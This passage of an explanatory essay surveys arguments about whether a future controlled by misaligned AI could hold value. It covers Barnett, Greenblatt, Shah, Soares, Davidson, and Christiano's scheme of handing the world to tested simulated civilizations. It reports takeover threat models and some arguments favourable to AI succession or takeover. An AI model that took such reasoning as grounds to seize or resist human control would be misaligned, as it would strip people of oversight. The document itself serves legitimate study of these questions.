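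The general form of the argument could apply to humans too, since they also differ from one another, and Carlsmith asks what would exempt them. He quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who argues that moral systems agree about ordinary cases, such as giving to charity, but diverge at the extremes. A utilitarian who followed the theory far enough might fill the universe with rats on heroin. Someone who took religious morality equally far might have everyone sing praises in giant cubes of semiprecious stone. Two utilitarians with slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure might each think the other's ideal universe as worthless as one full of paperclips. By the same argument, a person might even be at odds with their own future self, if reading a book or falling in love had changed their values a little. Neither Carlsmith nor Yudkowsky believes all this, but anyone who relies on the fragility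 of value needs a reason not to accept these conclusions.

One possible reason is that humans would come to agree if they reflected for long enough. Carlsmith calls this a strong and convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. He notes that Yudkowsky's reason for expecting AIs to drift also seems to apply to people. Yudkowsky argues that failed predictions correct false beliefs but nothing corrects goals in the same way, so an AI that reflects on its goals can end up almost anywhere. Soares adds that the first AI minds will be a mess of tangled parts, and that how they resolve their internal conflicts will depend on small details. Carlsmith points out that human minds are also like this. Humans have similar bodies, genes and upbringings, which makes them more alike than humans and AIs are, but nobody has shown how alike they need to be to reach agreement.

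Another reply is that people live together well enough without identical values because nobody has the power to optimize everything. Carlsmith has some sympathy with this. He thinks much of what looks like a problem about values is really about the balance of power, although he also expects a great many humans to do far better than paperclips even as dictators. A commenter on his essay added that if powerful agents with different values were always bad, ordinary population growth would be too, since every new person has different values and reduces everyone else's share of power. The commenter doubted that a world of 800 million people would suit him better than one of 8 billion. This is a fair point about ordinary life, but population growth doesn't let anyone optimize the whole future, so it is weak evidence about the extreme case. A balance of power also does little good by itself if all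 the parties to it have goals as worthless as making staples, thumbtacks or paperclips.

The most promising way to avoid this outcome is for one agent's values to include some concern for what others want. If A cares how things go by B's standards, then optimizing for A's values also serves B's. Yudkowsky and Soares say something similar about the design of AIs. Engineers wouldn't need to list every human value and weight it correctly if they could build a machine that wanted to do what people mean. They think this is well beyond current methods, but that humanity could solve it in principle.

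Carlsmith's objection matters most for AIs whose values are close to human ones. It applies much less to the paperclip maximizer, whose values are far from anyone's. Carlsmith himself says that even a mild effort to make paperclips produces very little that humans value directly. In that case, the "no free lunch" argument supports the conclusion without extremal Goodhart, and the remaining doubt is about by-products.

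### Hard thinking and "almost nothing"

Yudkowsky grants that the optimizer would think hard. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, he and Soares describe a superintelligence that wants to eat tasty cheesecake and can't work out the best recipe in advance. It has a billion galaxies, and might spend its first million years using up one of them to try every plausible kind of cheesecake, never making the same one twice. It would also investigate every technology with the slightest chance of helping. Once further improvements became negligible, it would turn the remaining galaxies into the best cheesecake it had found and eat that until the end of time.

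On the figures in *Varieties of Doom*, even one galaxy in a billion is far more than a maximizer would need to surpass human history, provided its thinking was worth as much as human life. So Yudkowsky and Soares's example is compatible with Taylor's modest claim. The disagreement is about whether the thinking would be worth that much, and largely about whether anyone would experience the exploring.

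The phrase "almost nothing of worth" also leaves some doubt about what he is measuring worth against. In the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares consider galaxies full of tiny brains that each feel the greatest possible pleasure forever, and they call this a tragedy *relative to* the richer and happier future that could have existed. A reader could agree and still think such a universe has a great deal of value compared with history or with empty space.

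They are less certain than the imagery of wastelands suggests that an AI would leave the universe joyless. If forced to give a number, they put the chance that a superintelligence would care about consciousness at "significantly less than" 50%, and the chance that it would care about happy consciousness lower still. In *Niceness is unnatural*, Soares also allows that an AI with no feeling for human art or humour "might be fine" if it had broad cosmopolitan virtues and let humans use a sizable portion of the stars as they liked. He adds that, with more luck, large parts of human value might have wide basins, so engineers could miss them by a fair distance and the AI would still end up with them.

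## The case that misaligned AIs could be worth as much as humanity's own descendants

In 2024, Matthew Barnett argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that a universe run by misaligned AIs might be worth about as much as one run by humanity's descendants. He judges a future by how well its inhabitants' lives go, whatever they want, while Yudkowsky and Soares judge it by whether it contains what humans value. Barnett was thinking of the AIs that people are likely to build, which he expects to absorb many human ideas because they will learn largely from human data. But much of his argument would also apply to a paperclip maximizer that had feelings.

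### Well-being, whoever has it

Barnett begins with total utilitarianism, the theory that the best outcome is the one with the largest sum of well-being. Hedonistic utilitarians measure well-being by how good experiences are, while preference utilitarians measure it by how much beings get what they want. In both versions, an AI's well-being counts as much as a human's.

Barnett compares an AI that wants a paperclip with a person who wants a luxury wristwatch, and neither desire seems much worthier to him. He places the value in the satisfaction, so a civilization of conscious paperclip maximizers who enjoyed their work could be worth a great deal even if the paperclips were worth nothing. He suspects that consciousness arises naturally in sufficiently complex minds, which would make such a civilization more than merely possible.

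If Barnett is right, a total utilitarian has reason to care about alignment only if aligned AI would lead to more well-being than misaligned AI. He considers two ways it might. Aligned AIs might be more likely to be conscious, or more likely to create other conscious beings on purpose. He finds the second more plausible, because some humans are total utilitarians and an aligned AI would presumably work for them too, but he still thinks the argument is weak.

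### What people would do with aligned AI

His main reason is that very few people are total utilitarians. Apart from having children, most people show little desire to add conscious beings to the universe, and when they do create them, it is often for another purpose, such as food. Many also have moral intuitions that conflict with maximising total welfare, such as preferring to preserve wild habitats rather than cover the land with data centres full of happy minds. An AI without those intuitions might do better by utilitarian standards.

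In an earlier post, Barnett predicted that people would use aligned AI mostly to benefit themselves, their families and their friends. Aligning AI would mainly make people much richer, he argued, and people today still spend mostly on themselves and those close to them, despite being many times richer than their ancestors. He cited 2019 figures showing that the median American household put 3.1% of its spending into gifts and charity. He predicted that even when people send probes to other galaxies, they will want a return on the investment. Someone could build an AI that worked for all sentient life, he wrote, but customers would prefer one that worked for them.

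The number of conscious AIs would then depend mostly on whether conscious workers were cheaper than unconscious ones, and this would be about equally true in an aligned future and a misaligned one. Barnett also thinks it at least somewhat likely that AIs able to suffer would be more productive or cheaper to train. In that case, he expects people to accept the suffering, as most now accept the suffering of farm animals.

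A commenter asked what selfish consumption would look like a million years from now. He expected people to run out of things to want for themselves and so to spend most resources on moral projects. Barnett replied that this is very unclear, since people today are not obviously more generous than their poorer ancestors. Household budgets are little evidence either way, because a family that has to pay for housing and a car is in a very different position from someone who owns a galaxy.

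Barnett concludes that, for a total utilitarian, the value of alignment work is very uncertain and "plausibly approximately neutral". He thinks either the human future or the misaligned AI future could be better, and sees no strong reason to expect the human one to be.

### Two other moral views

The conclusion changes for people who are not total utilitarians, such as those who value the survival of the human species for its own sake. For them, alignment is clearly valuable, and so is delaying AI if AI poses any real risk to the species. Barnett calls this view speciesist. He points out that, on this view, it would be better to hold back a cure for ageing for a century, letting billions of people die, if this lowered the chance of extinction by one percentage point.

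Others care mainly about people who are alive now or soon will be. They should also want alignment, because aligned AIs would protect and enrich those people, but Barnett thinks they should be wary of delaying advanced AI. Ageing will kill nearly everyone alive today unless someone finds a way to stop it, and AI might. He suspects that delay does these people more harm than good if the risk of extinction is below about one in three.

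That threshold comes from work by the economist Chad Jones, and it is sensitive to how quickly extra wealth loses its value. Jones found that a one-in-three gamble can be worth taking if each doubling of wealth adds the same amount of well-being. If extra wealth loses its value faster than that, the acceptable risk in his model is much lower, unless AI also lengthens lives. Barnett relies on this exception, so his case against delay depends heavily on AI curing diseases and slowing ageing.

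He finds the total utilitarian view and the view centred on present people most convincing. He therefore supports useful alignment work but generally opposes pausing AI.

### Value by accident and value on purpose

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, replied that Barnett had mostly focused on the wrong source of value. Greenblatt expects the "vast, vast majority" of value to come from people who set out to create it, and very little to arise as a by-product of economic activity. A computer running the best experiences anyone can design could contain far more well-being than the same computer designing spacecraft. Even if most people were selfish, making all of the roughly 10¹⁰ people happy would use very little of the universe's resources.

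The few who care about creating value might also buy most of the resources. Greenblatt imagines that 90% of wealth belongs to people who compete for status and 10% to people who have thought hard about ethics and want to do as much good as they can. The status-seekers might bid up the price of land on Earth or of the prettiest stars. Distant matter that could be used to build computers would then be cheap, and the altruists could buy nearly all of it.

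To illustrate how much depends on whether anyone spends resources to produce well-being, suppose that a unit of resources produces 1,000 units of well-being if someone spends it for that purpose, and 1 unit otherwise. Suppose also that each future has 100 units of resources.

| Future | Resources spent on creating well-being | Total well-being |
|---|---|---|
| Human-led | 10 | 10,090 |
| Misaligned AIs, less altruistic than humans | 1 | 1,099 |
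| Misaligned AIs, more altruistic than humans | 20 | 20,080 |

The by-products hardly matter in any row of the table. But the table doesn't favour humans, because the comparison depends on whether humans or AIs would spend more on creating well-being. Greenblatt acknowledged that his points don't make a clear case against misaligned AI. A commenter on *P(utopia) is more important than P(doom)* also treated the AI's altruism as the largest single factor, and thought an AI with partly utilitarian values would be only a few times less valuable than a fully utilitarian one.

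Barnett answered that happiness is worth the same whether a being creates it for itself or for someone else. If an AI gives itself an extremely intense good experience, he doesn't see why a utilitarian should prefer that it had created another AI to have the experience. In the table's terms, he denies that selfish spending has to be a thousand times less productive. Greenblatt replied that a selfish being has no reason to create more beings like itself, so there would be far fewer of them. He also doubted that AIs trained by current methods would care about their own experiences at all, and thought they would probably want to bring about certain outcomes in the world instead.

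Barnett then argued that numbers could instead favor the AIs. If alignment produces a small population of very rich humans, a much larger population of less wealthy AIs might contain more well-being. Greenblatt thought both amounts would be negligible compared with the well-being produced by computing power deliberately devoted to it.

Another commenter suggested that people dismiss Barnett's view because they think of intelligence as just the ability to optimize, separate from joy, curiosity and friendship. People who see it this way don't expect a future shaped by a misaligned AI to contain a civilization at all. The same commenter worried that AIs would spend much more time producing than consuming, so any fear or stress they felt while working could outweigh their pleasure in the results.

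### Are humans or AIs more likely to create value on purpose?

Greenblatt favors humans over AIs because he expects thoughtful people who reflect for long enough to reach broadly similar conclusions, close to his own roughly utilitarian ones, and he expects AIs to agree with him less. Training could leave an AI with complicated and rather specific values that omit things he cares about. Even if two minds both tried to maximize good experiences, they could disagree so much about which are best that one would produce only a hundredth as much value as the other with the same computer, judged by the other's standards.

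Rohin Shah, who works on AI alignment, made a similar case with a simple model. Imagine a million sets of values that a being could hold while still sharing humanity's basic moral concepts. Humans hold a thousand of them, including Shah's, so an aligned AI that weighted them equally would give his values a weight of 1/1,000. A misaligned AI holds some number *S*, drawn at random. Its chance of including his is *S*/1,000,000, and if it does include them, it gives them a weight of 1/*S*. His values therefore get an expected weight of

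(*S*/1,000,000) × (1/*S*) = 1/1,000,000,

which is a thousand times less than they get from the aligned AI. A utilitarian can make the same calculation.

Barnett pointed out that the next generation of humans will also draw some of its values afresh. Utilitarianism, for example, barely existed as a cultural force 500 years ago. Barnett argued that anyone who finds Shah's model alarming should therefore worry about their grandchildren too. Shah replied that he does worry about them a little, but that he has far more in common with future humans than with misaligned AIs.

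Barnett and Shah also disagreed about how likely AIs are to be utilitarian. Barnett thinks creating lots of good experiences is a fairly simple goal that many kinds of conscious beings might come up with. In his view, humans aren't especially devoted to it, so AIs could easily be more devoted. Shah suspects people become utilitarians partly because they feel pleasure and pain and have empathy. An AI might lack any of these, and he thinks a mind that differs from ours will on average have fewer of the traits that make some humans utilitarian.

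This is better than a guess, but it doesn't justify a factor of a thousand, which comes entirely from the numbers Shah chose for his model. He agreed with Barnett that alignment work could turn out neutral for a total utilitarian, and added that it could even be negative. He objected to Barnett using such a weak conclusion to make readers less sympathetic to slowing AI down.

Another argument for keeping humans in charge doesn't require them to be better than AIs. If AIs prove to be worthy successors, humans can hand over the universe later, whereas a takeover would be hard to undo. Barnett replied that this assumes there is something special about human values, and that today's humans will die and lose control to their successors anyway. Greenblatt, trying to clarify the dispute, said the option to hand over later is worth having only if whoever controls the resources would make reasonable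 choices with them. He also thought Barnett's assumptions supported an unusual policy. If people and misaligned AIs would both waste most of the universe, humanity should consider handing most of it to a carefully designed successor with moral views that people broadly accept.

### How much value would be left?

In answers to a LessWrong post about whether a misaligned AI's future "rounds to zero", Greenblatt guessed that a future controlled by humans would have about two thirds of the value of one he controlled himself, and that a future controlled by a misaligned AI would have about a ninth. The human future would therefore be worth about six times as much as the AI's. He called the figures "incredibly unconfident".

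Those figures leave out what Greenblatt calls acausal trade, meaning deals between agents who can never communicate. Each predicts what the other would want and do, and acts expecting the other to reciprocate. An AI that controlled our part of the universe might build something that a civilization beyond its reach would value, because it predicts the civilization will do the same for it. If that civilization cares about some of the things Greenblatt cares about, part of our universe would go to those things even if the AI was indifferent to them. He guessed that perhaps half the value of a misaligned AI's future would come from such trades, and the other half from what the AI itself wanted.

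One commenter replied that both halves could be negative. A misaligned AI might cause suffering in pursuit of its goals, threaten distant civilizations, or compete with better agents for influence over vulnerable AIs elsewhere. If most of our universe's importance lay in its effect on distant agents, this harm could outweigh anything good the AI did nearby. Greenblatt was more optimistic, thinking it unlikely that agents would extort more than 5% of usable resources and guessing that gains from trade might be worth 10% of our universe. He also thought the worst use of a computer might be five times as bad as the best use is good, but he saw no strong reason to expect an AI to aim for the worst.

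Soares expects much less to survive. In 2022, he graded possible futures on a scale with seven levels:

- **Strong utopia:** at least 95% of the future's potential value.
- **Weak utopia:** less than that, but still at least as good as filling space with glorious merely human civilizations.
- **Pretty good:** at least as good as filling space with lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022.
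- **Conscious meh:** worse than that, but no worse than an empty universe, with plenty of conscious experience.
- **Unconscious meh:** the same range of value, with little or no experience.
- **Weak dystopia:** worse than an empty universe.
- **Strong dystopia:** about as bad as physics allows.

He then gave rough probabilities for each level under several scenarios, and warned that they were unstable. *Solving alignment isn't enough for a flourishing future* cites him as giving aligned superintelligence a 100% chance of leading to utopia. He expected misaligned AI to lead to a wasteland by default. His example of the unconscious "meh" level is a universe filled with tiny molecular squiggles, so his standard bad outcome is about as good as nothing.

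Greenblatt's ninth and Soares's wasteland both rest on personal judgement, and nobody has any data on how such futures turn out.

### If aliens would use the galaxies instead

Greenblatt also thinks misaligned AI is probably somewhat worse than Earth never producing a spacefaring civilization, but considerably better than nobody ever making heavy use of the galaxies. Both can be true because, if humanity died out and left no AI behind, aliens might eventually use the resources that an expanding AI would have taken.

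Soares thinks there are probably aliens who could reach us. Humans seem to have appeared early in the history of the universe, which he takes as evidence that life evolves readily and that expanding civilizations will claim most of space, leaving little room for latecomers. The nearest aliens are probably more than 100 million light-years away, since closer ones would already be here. He guesses that a third of technologically advanced species destroy themselves with misaligned AI.

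He also expects an alien-run future to be much better than an empty universe on average, though not as good as a human-led one. His main doubt is whether the aliens would be sentient. He thinks there is about a 25% chance that his current understanding contains a huge mistake. If it doesn't, he puts the odds at two or three to one against many advanced species being sentient. Still, he expects humanity's present approach to AI to produce something drastically worse than a random alien species would. A commenter on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* summarized Yudkowsky's view similarly, saying that kindness depends on so many accidents that aliens might have a 5% chance of having it and machine-learning systems roughly no chance.

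Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that a misaligned AI would achieve a ninth of the best possible value, and that aliens would achieve a third of the best possible value from whatever resources they reached. If aliens eventually reached half of the resources, they would produce a sixth of the best possible value, so the AI's arrival would make things worse. If they reached only a tenth, they would produce a thirtieth, so the AI would be an improvement.

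This matters when comparing an AI takeover with an asteroid that kills everyone, because if Soares is right about aliens, the universe might not stay empty after the asteroid. It doesn't affect Barnett's comparison between AIs and surviving humans, since both would keep the aliens out.

### How good is the human alternative?

Barnett's case is stronger if a human-led future would be disappointing. Several writers now reject the common view, described in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, that the outcome will be all or nothing and depend only on whether we align AI. *Solving alignment isn't enough for a flourishing future* points out that an AI that faithfully does the tasks people set it won't by itself bring about moral progress, prevent catastrophic conflict or protect digital minds.

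The philosopher William MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, a series of essays for the research organization Forethought, looks for ways to improve the futures in which humanity survives. He contrasts this with the usual aim of avoiding extinction and misaligned takeover, which he groups together as futures worth roughly zero. Improving the futures in which humanity survives could add more expected value than preventing takeover. For example, if there is a 20% chance of a takeover that yields 1% of the best possible value, and a human-led future would yield 10%, then preventing the takeover gains 1.8 percentage points, while raising the human-led future from 10% to 15% gains 4 points even if the takeover risk stays the same.

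Even if humans would achieve little of the future's possible value, it doesn't follow that AIs would achieve as much. If humans would fall short because few possible futures are great, AIs with stranger values would probably fall further short. Barnett's argument requires humans to fall short for reasons that apply less to AIs. Selfishness could be one, if AIs turn out to be less selfish.

Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, gives some reason to think misaligned AIs could be worth as much as humanity's own descendants. He compares an AI takeover with a takeover by one person or a small group using AI, which is a lower bar than the broad human control that most of Barnett's critics have in mind. He argues that humans fall far short of their own moral standards, and that current AI models are much nicer, more patient, more honest and less selfish than people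 are. He therefore expects future AIs to live up to human standards better than a randomly chosen human would. In the version in Forethought's newsletter, he adds that developers will train future models more heavily to do economically useful work, with a smaller share of training in being helpful, honest and harmless, which could make them less nice.

But the AI that takes over wouldn't be a typical one. One passage in the discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* makes this point in terms of variance. People's values may not differ much, whereas nobody knows what an advanced AI's values will be. Suppose humans all score between 4 and 6 out of 10 for decency, while AIs average 7 but one in ten scores 0. If only the least decent humans and AIs would seize power, the human ruler would score 4 and the AI ruler 0, even though the average AI is more decent than any human.

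Greenblatt makes the same adjustment in his estimates, because the makers of an AI that has seized control must have failed to give it values against doing so. A related problem arose when Barnett argued that developers face strong pressure to make AIs kind. Shah took this to mean that Barnett's "unaligned" AIs had already undergone a good deal of successful alignment work. A commenter on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* recalled that several people had previously compared human and AI takeover and concluded that human takeover was probably better in expectation.

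## The case for handing over to an AI that would have done the same for us

Barnett and his critics mostly argue about how much value misaligned AIs would create on average. Paul Christiano was more interested in which unaligned AIs people should be happy to see flourish. He addressed that question in 2018, while working at OpenAI, in his essay *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* and on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, an organization that gives advice on high-impact careers.

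He thought two groups had dismissed the question too quickly. Some machine-learning researchers assumed that a sophisticated AI pursuing its own goals would be an improvement on humans, as humans are on bacteria. Many people working on alignment assumed that no unaligned AI could be a good outcome. His argument against the second group is the stranger of the two. It involves breeding simulated aliens, and partway through he warned readers that they might find it insane.

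### How good a good successor has to be

By definition, Christiano would rather hand control to a good successor than gamble on alignment with a 10% risk of extinction. If an aligned future is worth 1 and extinction is worth 0, the gamble is worth

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9,

so a good successor has to achieve at least 90% of what an aligned AI would. The bar rises a little if extinction is better than nothing. If aliens would eventually use our galaxies to produce a sixth of the best possible value, for instance, the gamble is worth nearly 0.92. An aligned AI passes trivially, because people who hand it the keys don't give up any control.

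He explained on the podcast why he was looking for AIs this good. If an unaligned AI would do half as well as humans, preventing it would still be half as important as preventing extinction, and a factor of two wouldn't change people's priorities much. An AI that came close to the best possible outcome would change their priorities, because people could then fail at alignment without losing much. He agreed that most possible AIs wouldn't come close.

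Christiano tentatively guessed that unaligned AIs flourishing on their own terms would recover 25% of the expected value that people lose by building them. He said that more thought could move the number down to 0% or above 90%. For example, if an aligned future is worth 100 and there is a 20% chance of getting an unaligned AI instead, the expected loss is 20 if the AI's future is worthless. On Christiano's guess, the value of the AI's future would recover 5 of that 20.

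The guess is most naturally read as an average, which could arise in at least two ways. A quarter of unaligned AIs might be superb and the rest worthless, in which case learning to recognize the superb ones would be extremely useful. Or they might all achieve about a quarter of the possible value, in which case none would come near 90% and there would be no good successors to find. Greenblatt's guess that a human future would be worth about six times as much as a misaligned AI's implies a similar average.

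### An AI whose welfare matters and an AI that wants good things

A being is a moral patient if its welfare matters for its own sake, for example because it can suffer. Christiano distinguishes this from having good preferences, which means that it would be good if the being got what it wanted. A paperclip maximizer that suffered whenever it ran short of metal would be a moral patient without good preferences. An AI with no experiences could still have good preferences if it wanted to fill the galaxies with happy and varied lives.

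Christiano thinks an AI's preferences matter far more than its experiences for the long-run future, probably because an AI in charge of the universe would also decide what happens to all the matter outside itself. If the objects an AI wanted to exist happened to be conscious, he still wouldn't expect much valuable experience, because nobody would be optimizing for it. Greenblatt makes a similar point in his reply to Barnett. The distinction matters less to Barnett, who thinks a conscious being's satisfaction is valuable whatever the being wanted.

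Christiano worries that compassionate people will confuse the two properties and so, when they argue that AI welfare matters, will unknowingly also argue that people should be happy with whatever AIs choose to do. The first claim doesn't imply the second, just as someone can think it wrong to torture a tyrant without wanting the tyrant to rule.

Christiano expects the confusion to get worse as developers learn to build AIs optimized to attract sympathy. He imagines an AI with roughly the motives of PepsiCo that is better than humans at seeming human, so that anyone who doubts it looks like a moral monster. If people sympathize with every AI that can look sympathetic, they can no longer steer towards the ones that deserve it. He also acknowledges the opposite risk, that humans will be terrible to AIs that do deserve sympathy. His answer to both risks is to find out what kind of minds people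 are building, and to treat those minds with compassion in the meantime.

He kept to this distinction in a later interview with the podcaster Patel, *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*. He thought there was a significant chance that people would eventually build AIs that it would be seriously wrong to mistreat, and he didn't rule it out for the models of the time. He most disliked the prospect of companies accepting that AIs may be persons and still making vast numbers of them for profit. He preferred to stop building such systems until people understand them, and to build tools that help humans think without being moral patients themselves. So if AIs are moral patients, Christiano takes that as a reason to be careful about creating them, but giving them the universe would need a separate argument.

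### The golden rule, applied to aliens

The argument starts from the golden rule, that we should treat others as we would want them to treat us. Christiano says he holds to it for more than the favours he might get in return. He wants to relieve the suffering of very poor people and of animals on factory farms, who can offer him little, largely because he would want them to do the same for him if their situations were reversed.

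He would similarly hesitate to let the people of Earth harm the people of Alpha Centauri for Earth's benefit, for many of the reasons he would object to one country doing this to another. If alignment is difficult, he argues, our relationship with an unaligned AI may be like our relationship with those aliens. We hold all the power because we got here first. We could use it to refuse to build any unaligned AI, but in trying to build an aligned one we might go extinct or end up with an AI that nobody would be happy with. A "good cosmic citizen" might prefer to hand over control to an utterly alien AI.

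Christiano says he would find this argument extremely compelling if the AI came from exactly the same distribution over possible civilizations as we do, as if the process that produced humans had run again and happened to turn out differently. He appeals to a veil of ignorance, an imaginary position in which people choose rules without knowing who they will be. Behind the veil, our values are as likely to be those of the new species as those of the old one, so there is no reason to favour whoever came first. Real AIs come from a different process, which he admits makes the situation very confusing.

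The comparison with Alpha Centauri is also weak because the people there already exist and would be worse off if we attacked them, whereas an AI that nobody builds doesn't exist to be wronged. The veil of ignorance avoids this problem only if the people behind it take into account beings who might never exist.

A more familiar version of the argument compares us to our ancestors. We would be unhappy if they had gone to great lengths to impose their values on us, so perhaps we shouldn't do the same to our AI successors. Christiano thought the analogy was reasonable to consider but gave it little weight. Rob Wiblin, interviewing him for 80,000 Hours, pointed out that humans from 500 years ago were built very much like us, while an AI might be completely different.

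### A scheme for swapping worlds

To show that at least one kind of unaligned AI would be a good successor, Christiano describes a way of making an AI that meets the condition of symmetry. He calls it implausible and "hideously intractable", and he doesn't propose that anyone try it. The scheme works like this:

1. A civilization simulates a planet like its own and runs evolution there, restarting as often as necessary, until an intelligent species appears and develops a civilization.
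2. It tests whether the simulated civilization would follow this same scheme, handing control to simulated aliens of its own instead of accepting a 10% risk of extinction.
3. If the simulated civilization would refuse, its makers don't let it out, and they try again with another.
4. If it would agree, they show it the real world shortly before it reaches their own level of maturity, and give it control.

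The successor in this scheme is a whole people, and it counts as an AI because it runs on a computer. It is also unaligned, because these people have their own goals and are not trying to serve their makers.

On the podcast, Wiblin asked why this would make anyone safer. AI is dangerous partly because machines may think far faster than human brains. The simulated people already run on computers, perhaps a thousand times faster than biological people, so an AI they built wouldn't be far ahead of them. They could also have a much larger effective population, and an ecological disaster wouldn't wipe them out. Christiano compares their position to ours if we had learned to upload human minds efficiently. They would still have to align any AI they built, but he thinks the problem would be easier for them.

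The makers could test a civilization by simulating many individuals and groups facing the relevant choices and predicting the outcome from those, without running the whole civilization up to the moment of decision. Christiano suggests that someone simulating humans might predict what the modern world would do without running a population of more than 100,000. If only one civilization in ten is willing to follow the scheme, the makers need about ten attempts, and so about ten times as much computation.

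### What the test is for

Christiano argues that if every civilization followed the scheme, each would give up its home and get a new one from the aliens who had simulated it. On the podcast, he compared this to musical chairs. The same mixture of values would control the universe as before, only in different places, and nobody would have taken a 10% chance of extinction.

But some civilizations won't follow it, so a civilization that hands its world to any other may give it to one that would never have returned the favour. Suppose 400 out of 1,000 civilizations are willing to hand over. The other 600 always take the gamble, so 540 of them end up with an aligned AI and 60 go extinct. The willing 400 have three options.

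| What the 400 willing civilizations do | Worlds in willing hands | Worlds in unwilling hands | Worlds lost to extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble on alignment | 360 | 540 | 100 |
| Swap without testing | 160 | 780 | 60 |
| Swap only with those that pass the test | 400 | 540 | 60 |

If the 400 gamble, they keep 90% of their worlds. If they swap without testing, only about 40% of the civilizations they let out would have done the same for them, so 240 worlds go to civilizations that wouldn't have. If they test first, all 400 worlds stay with willing civilizations.

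Swapping without testing is acceptable by some standards. It saves 40 worlds from extinction, just as the tested swap does, and Christiano notes that some moral views would accept the transfer from nice civilizations to mean ones. But anyone who wants willing civilizations to control as many worlds as possible should prefer the gamble unless more than 90% of civilizations are willing. With perfect tests, swapping beats gambling no matter how few civilizations are willing, as long as the willing ones have the resources for the search.

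A civilization should count as willing to hand over its world only if it would first test whether the recipients would do the same. One that would give its world to the first aliens it managed to simulate might well give it to an unwilling civilization, so letting it out would be little better than choosing at random.

The table assumes that the tests never go wrong and that civilizations are safe once they have swapped. It also assumes that a world is equally good when run by anyone willing to swap, but a civilization that cares about its own art or idea of a good life may strongly prefer to keep its own world.

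### Why a selfish civilization might take part

Such a civilization needs some reason to take part besides kindness, and Christiano offers it two.

One argument comes from *updateless decision theory*, under which, roughly, agents should follow the policy they would have committed to before learning who or where they were. Before a willing civilization learns what it values, it can see that tested swaps would leave all 400 willing civilizations' worlds in willing hands, while gambling would leave only 360. It would therefore commit to swapping, and under the theory it should keep that commitment even after it learns that it has a good planet. A related argument is that civilizations that reason alike tend to decide alike. When one hands over its world, that is evidence that others are doing the same, including some that will hand theirs to a civilization that shares the first one's values.

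The other reason is meant to work for a causal decision theorist, who counts only what an action causes. Christiano argues that a civilization can't tell whether it is really deciding whether to simulate aliens or is itself being simulated in somebody else's test. If it is being simulated, following the scheme causes something very valuable, because its makers see this and let it out. Without that possibility, a causal decision theorist should apparently keep the planet, since handing it over doesn't cause distant aliens to hand over theirs.

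The figures from the table show how this could work. Suppose each of the 400 willing civilizations tests one simulated civilization after another until it finds a willing one. That takes an average of 2.5 tests each, or 1,000 in total. A civilization facing the choice is then equally likely to be one of the 1,000 outside the simulations or one of the 1,000 inside them. Suppose also that it is completely selfish, valuing its own control of a world at 1 and everything else at 0.

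- If it follows the scheme, it gains a world if it is inside and loses its own if it is outside, so it can expect 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5.
- If it gambles, it gets nothing if it is inside and has a 90% chance of keeping its world if it is outside, so it can expect 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45.

Even this civilization does slightly better by handing over. The share of willing civilizations does not affect the sum, because if fewer were willing, each would need more attempts, and the number of tests would still be about 1,000.

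The margin is thin, though, because the example gives even odds of being inside a test, and a selfish civilization should gamble if it puts the chance below about 47%. Those even odds come entirely from assuming that every willing civilization runs such tests, and nobody has any evidence that they are happening. Christiano adds that the argument depends on how well the makers can read a civilization's intentions, and on whether it could act nice during the test and defect afterwards. The updateless argument applies even to a civilization that is certain it is outside a test, but it requires an unusual theory of rational choice.

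Similar reasoning could give an unaligned AI a reason to spare humanity. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, a later online post, argues that an AI that has taken over would gain little from using one more planet, but would have a strong reason to avoid being shut down if it might be in a simulation. The post describes this as basically the same as acausal trade. If it works, it protects people on Earth but doesn't improve what the AI does with the remaining galaxies, which are Christiano's main concern.

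### Kindness or strategy?

A commenter on the essay asked whether the golden rule was part of Christiano's values or a consequence of his decision theory. Someone who cares about aliens for their own sake, and also has strategic reasons to be generous to them, could count the same intuition twice and end up too nice. Christiano replied that the intuition came before any clear distinction between values and decision theory. If decision theory explained it, he would partly discount it as evidence about his values, though he might endorse some double counting.

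The same commenter distinguished *directly* good successors, which use our part of the universe in ways we value, from *indirectly* good ones, which may not. By handing over to the indirect kind, we in some sense bring it about that aligned AIs get control of places far away. Christiano leaned weakly towards caring more about the indirect kind, but warned that the boundary between the two was muddled.

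The 90% threshold is a fair test of a directly good successor, since it measures what the AI would do here, but not of an indirectly good one. An indirectly good successor could fill our galaxies with things we find pointless and still be the right choice, provided that enough distant civilizations would make the same choice in our favour. A paperclip maximizer could never qualify as directly good, and it would qualify as indirectly good only if it were the kind of agent that would have handed its own world to us.

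### From simulated aliens to other AIs

Christiano thinks that if any good successors exist, there are probably lots of them, and the important problem is to find the boundary. He changes the simulation a little at a time and asks whether it still matters morally that people hand over to the result. He considers making the simulated planets 10% larger or smaller than real ones, choosing random events that favour the development of life, and replacing a large evolving population with a smaller one over more generations. His intuitions are weak, but he doubts that any of these changes makes a big difference.

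The changes matter more to the decision-theoretic arguments than to the golden rule, because those arguments depend on the test being realistic. A civilization that knows it is in a test might hand over just to get out. Its makers would therefore have to give it a fossil record and sky convincing enough that its people believed they had evolved naturally. Christiano points out that we can't be sure our own history and sky are genuine.

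Someone who believes in objective moral facts might accept an even wider range of successors. If humans discovered such facts by thinking, another intelligent species might too. Wiblin suggested that humans may have done better than average, since many agents might not have a concept of morality at all. Christiano, who said he didn't know this branch of philosophy well, thought that early moral errors matter little if a species is on the right path of deliberation. On that view, a species could start out quite a bit worse than humans and still be a good successor.

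Companies build AIs by training them on data and rewards, so these AIs have no evolutionary history like ours and are very different from anything that small changes to a simulated Earth would produce. Christiano says the hard question is how happy people should be with an AI when the process that made it is only loosely analogous to evolution. The scheme doesn't resolve that question. For those who accept the moral or strategic reasoning behind it, the scheme supports the claim that good successors are possible, but it provides very little evidence about how common they are.

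### Why he would still choose an aligned AI

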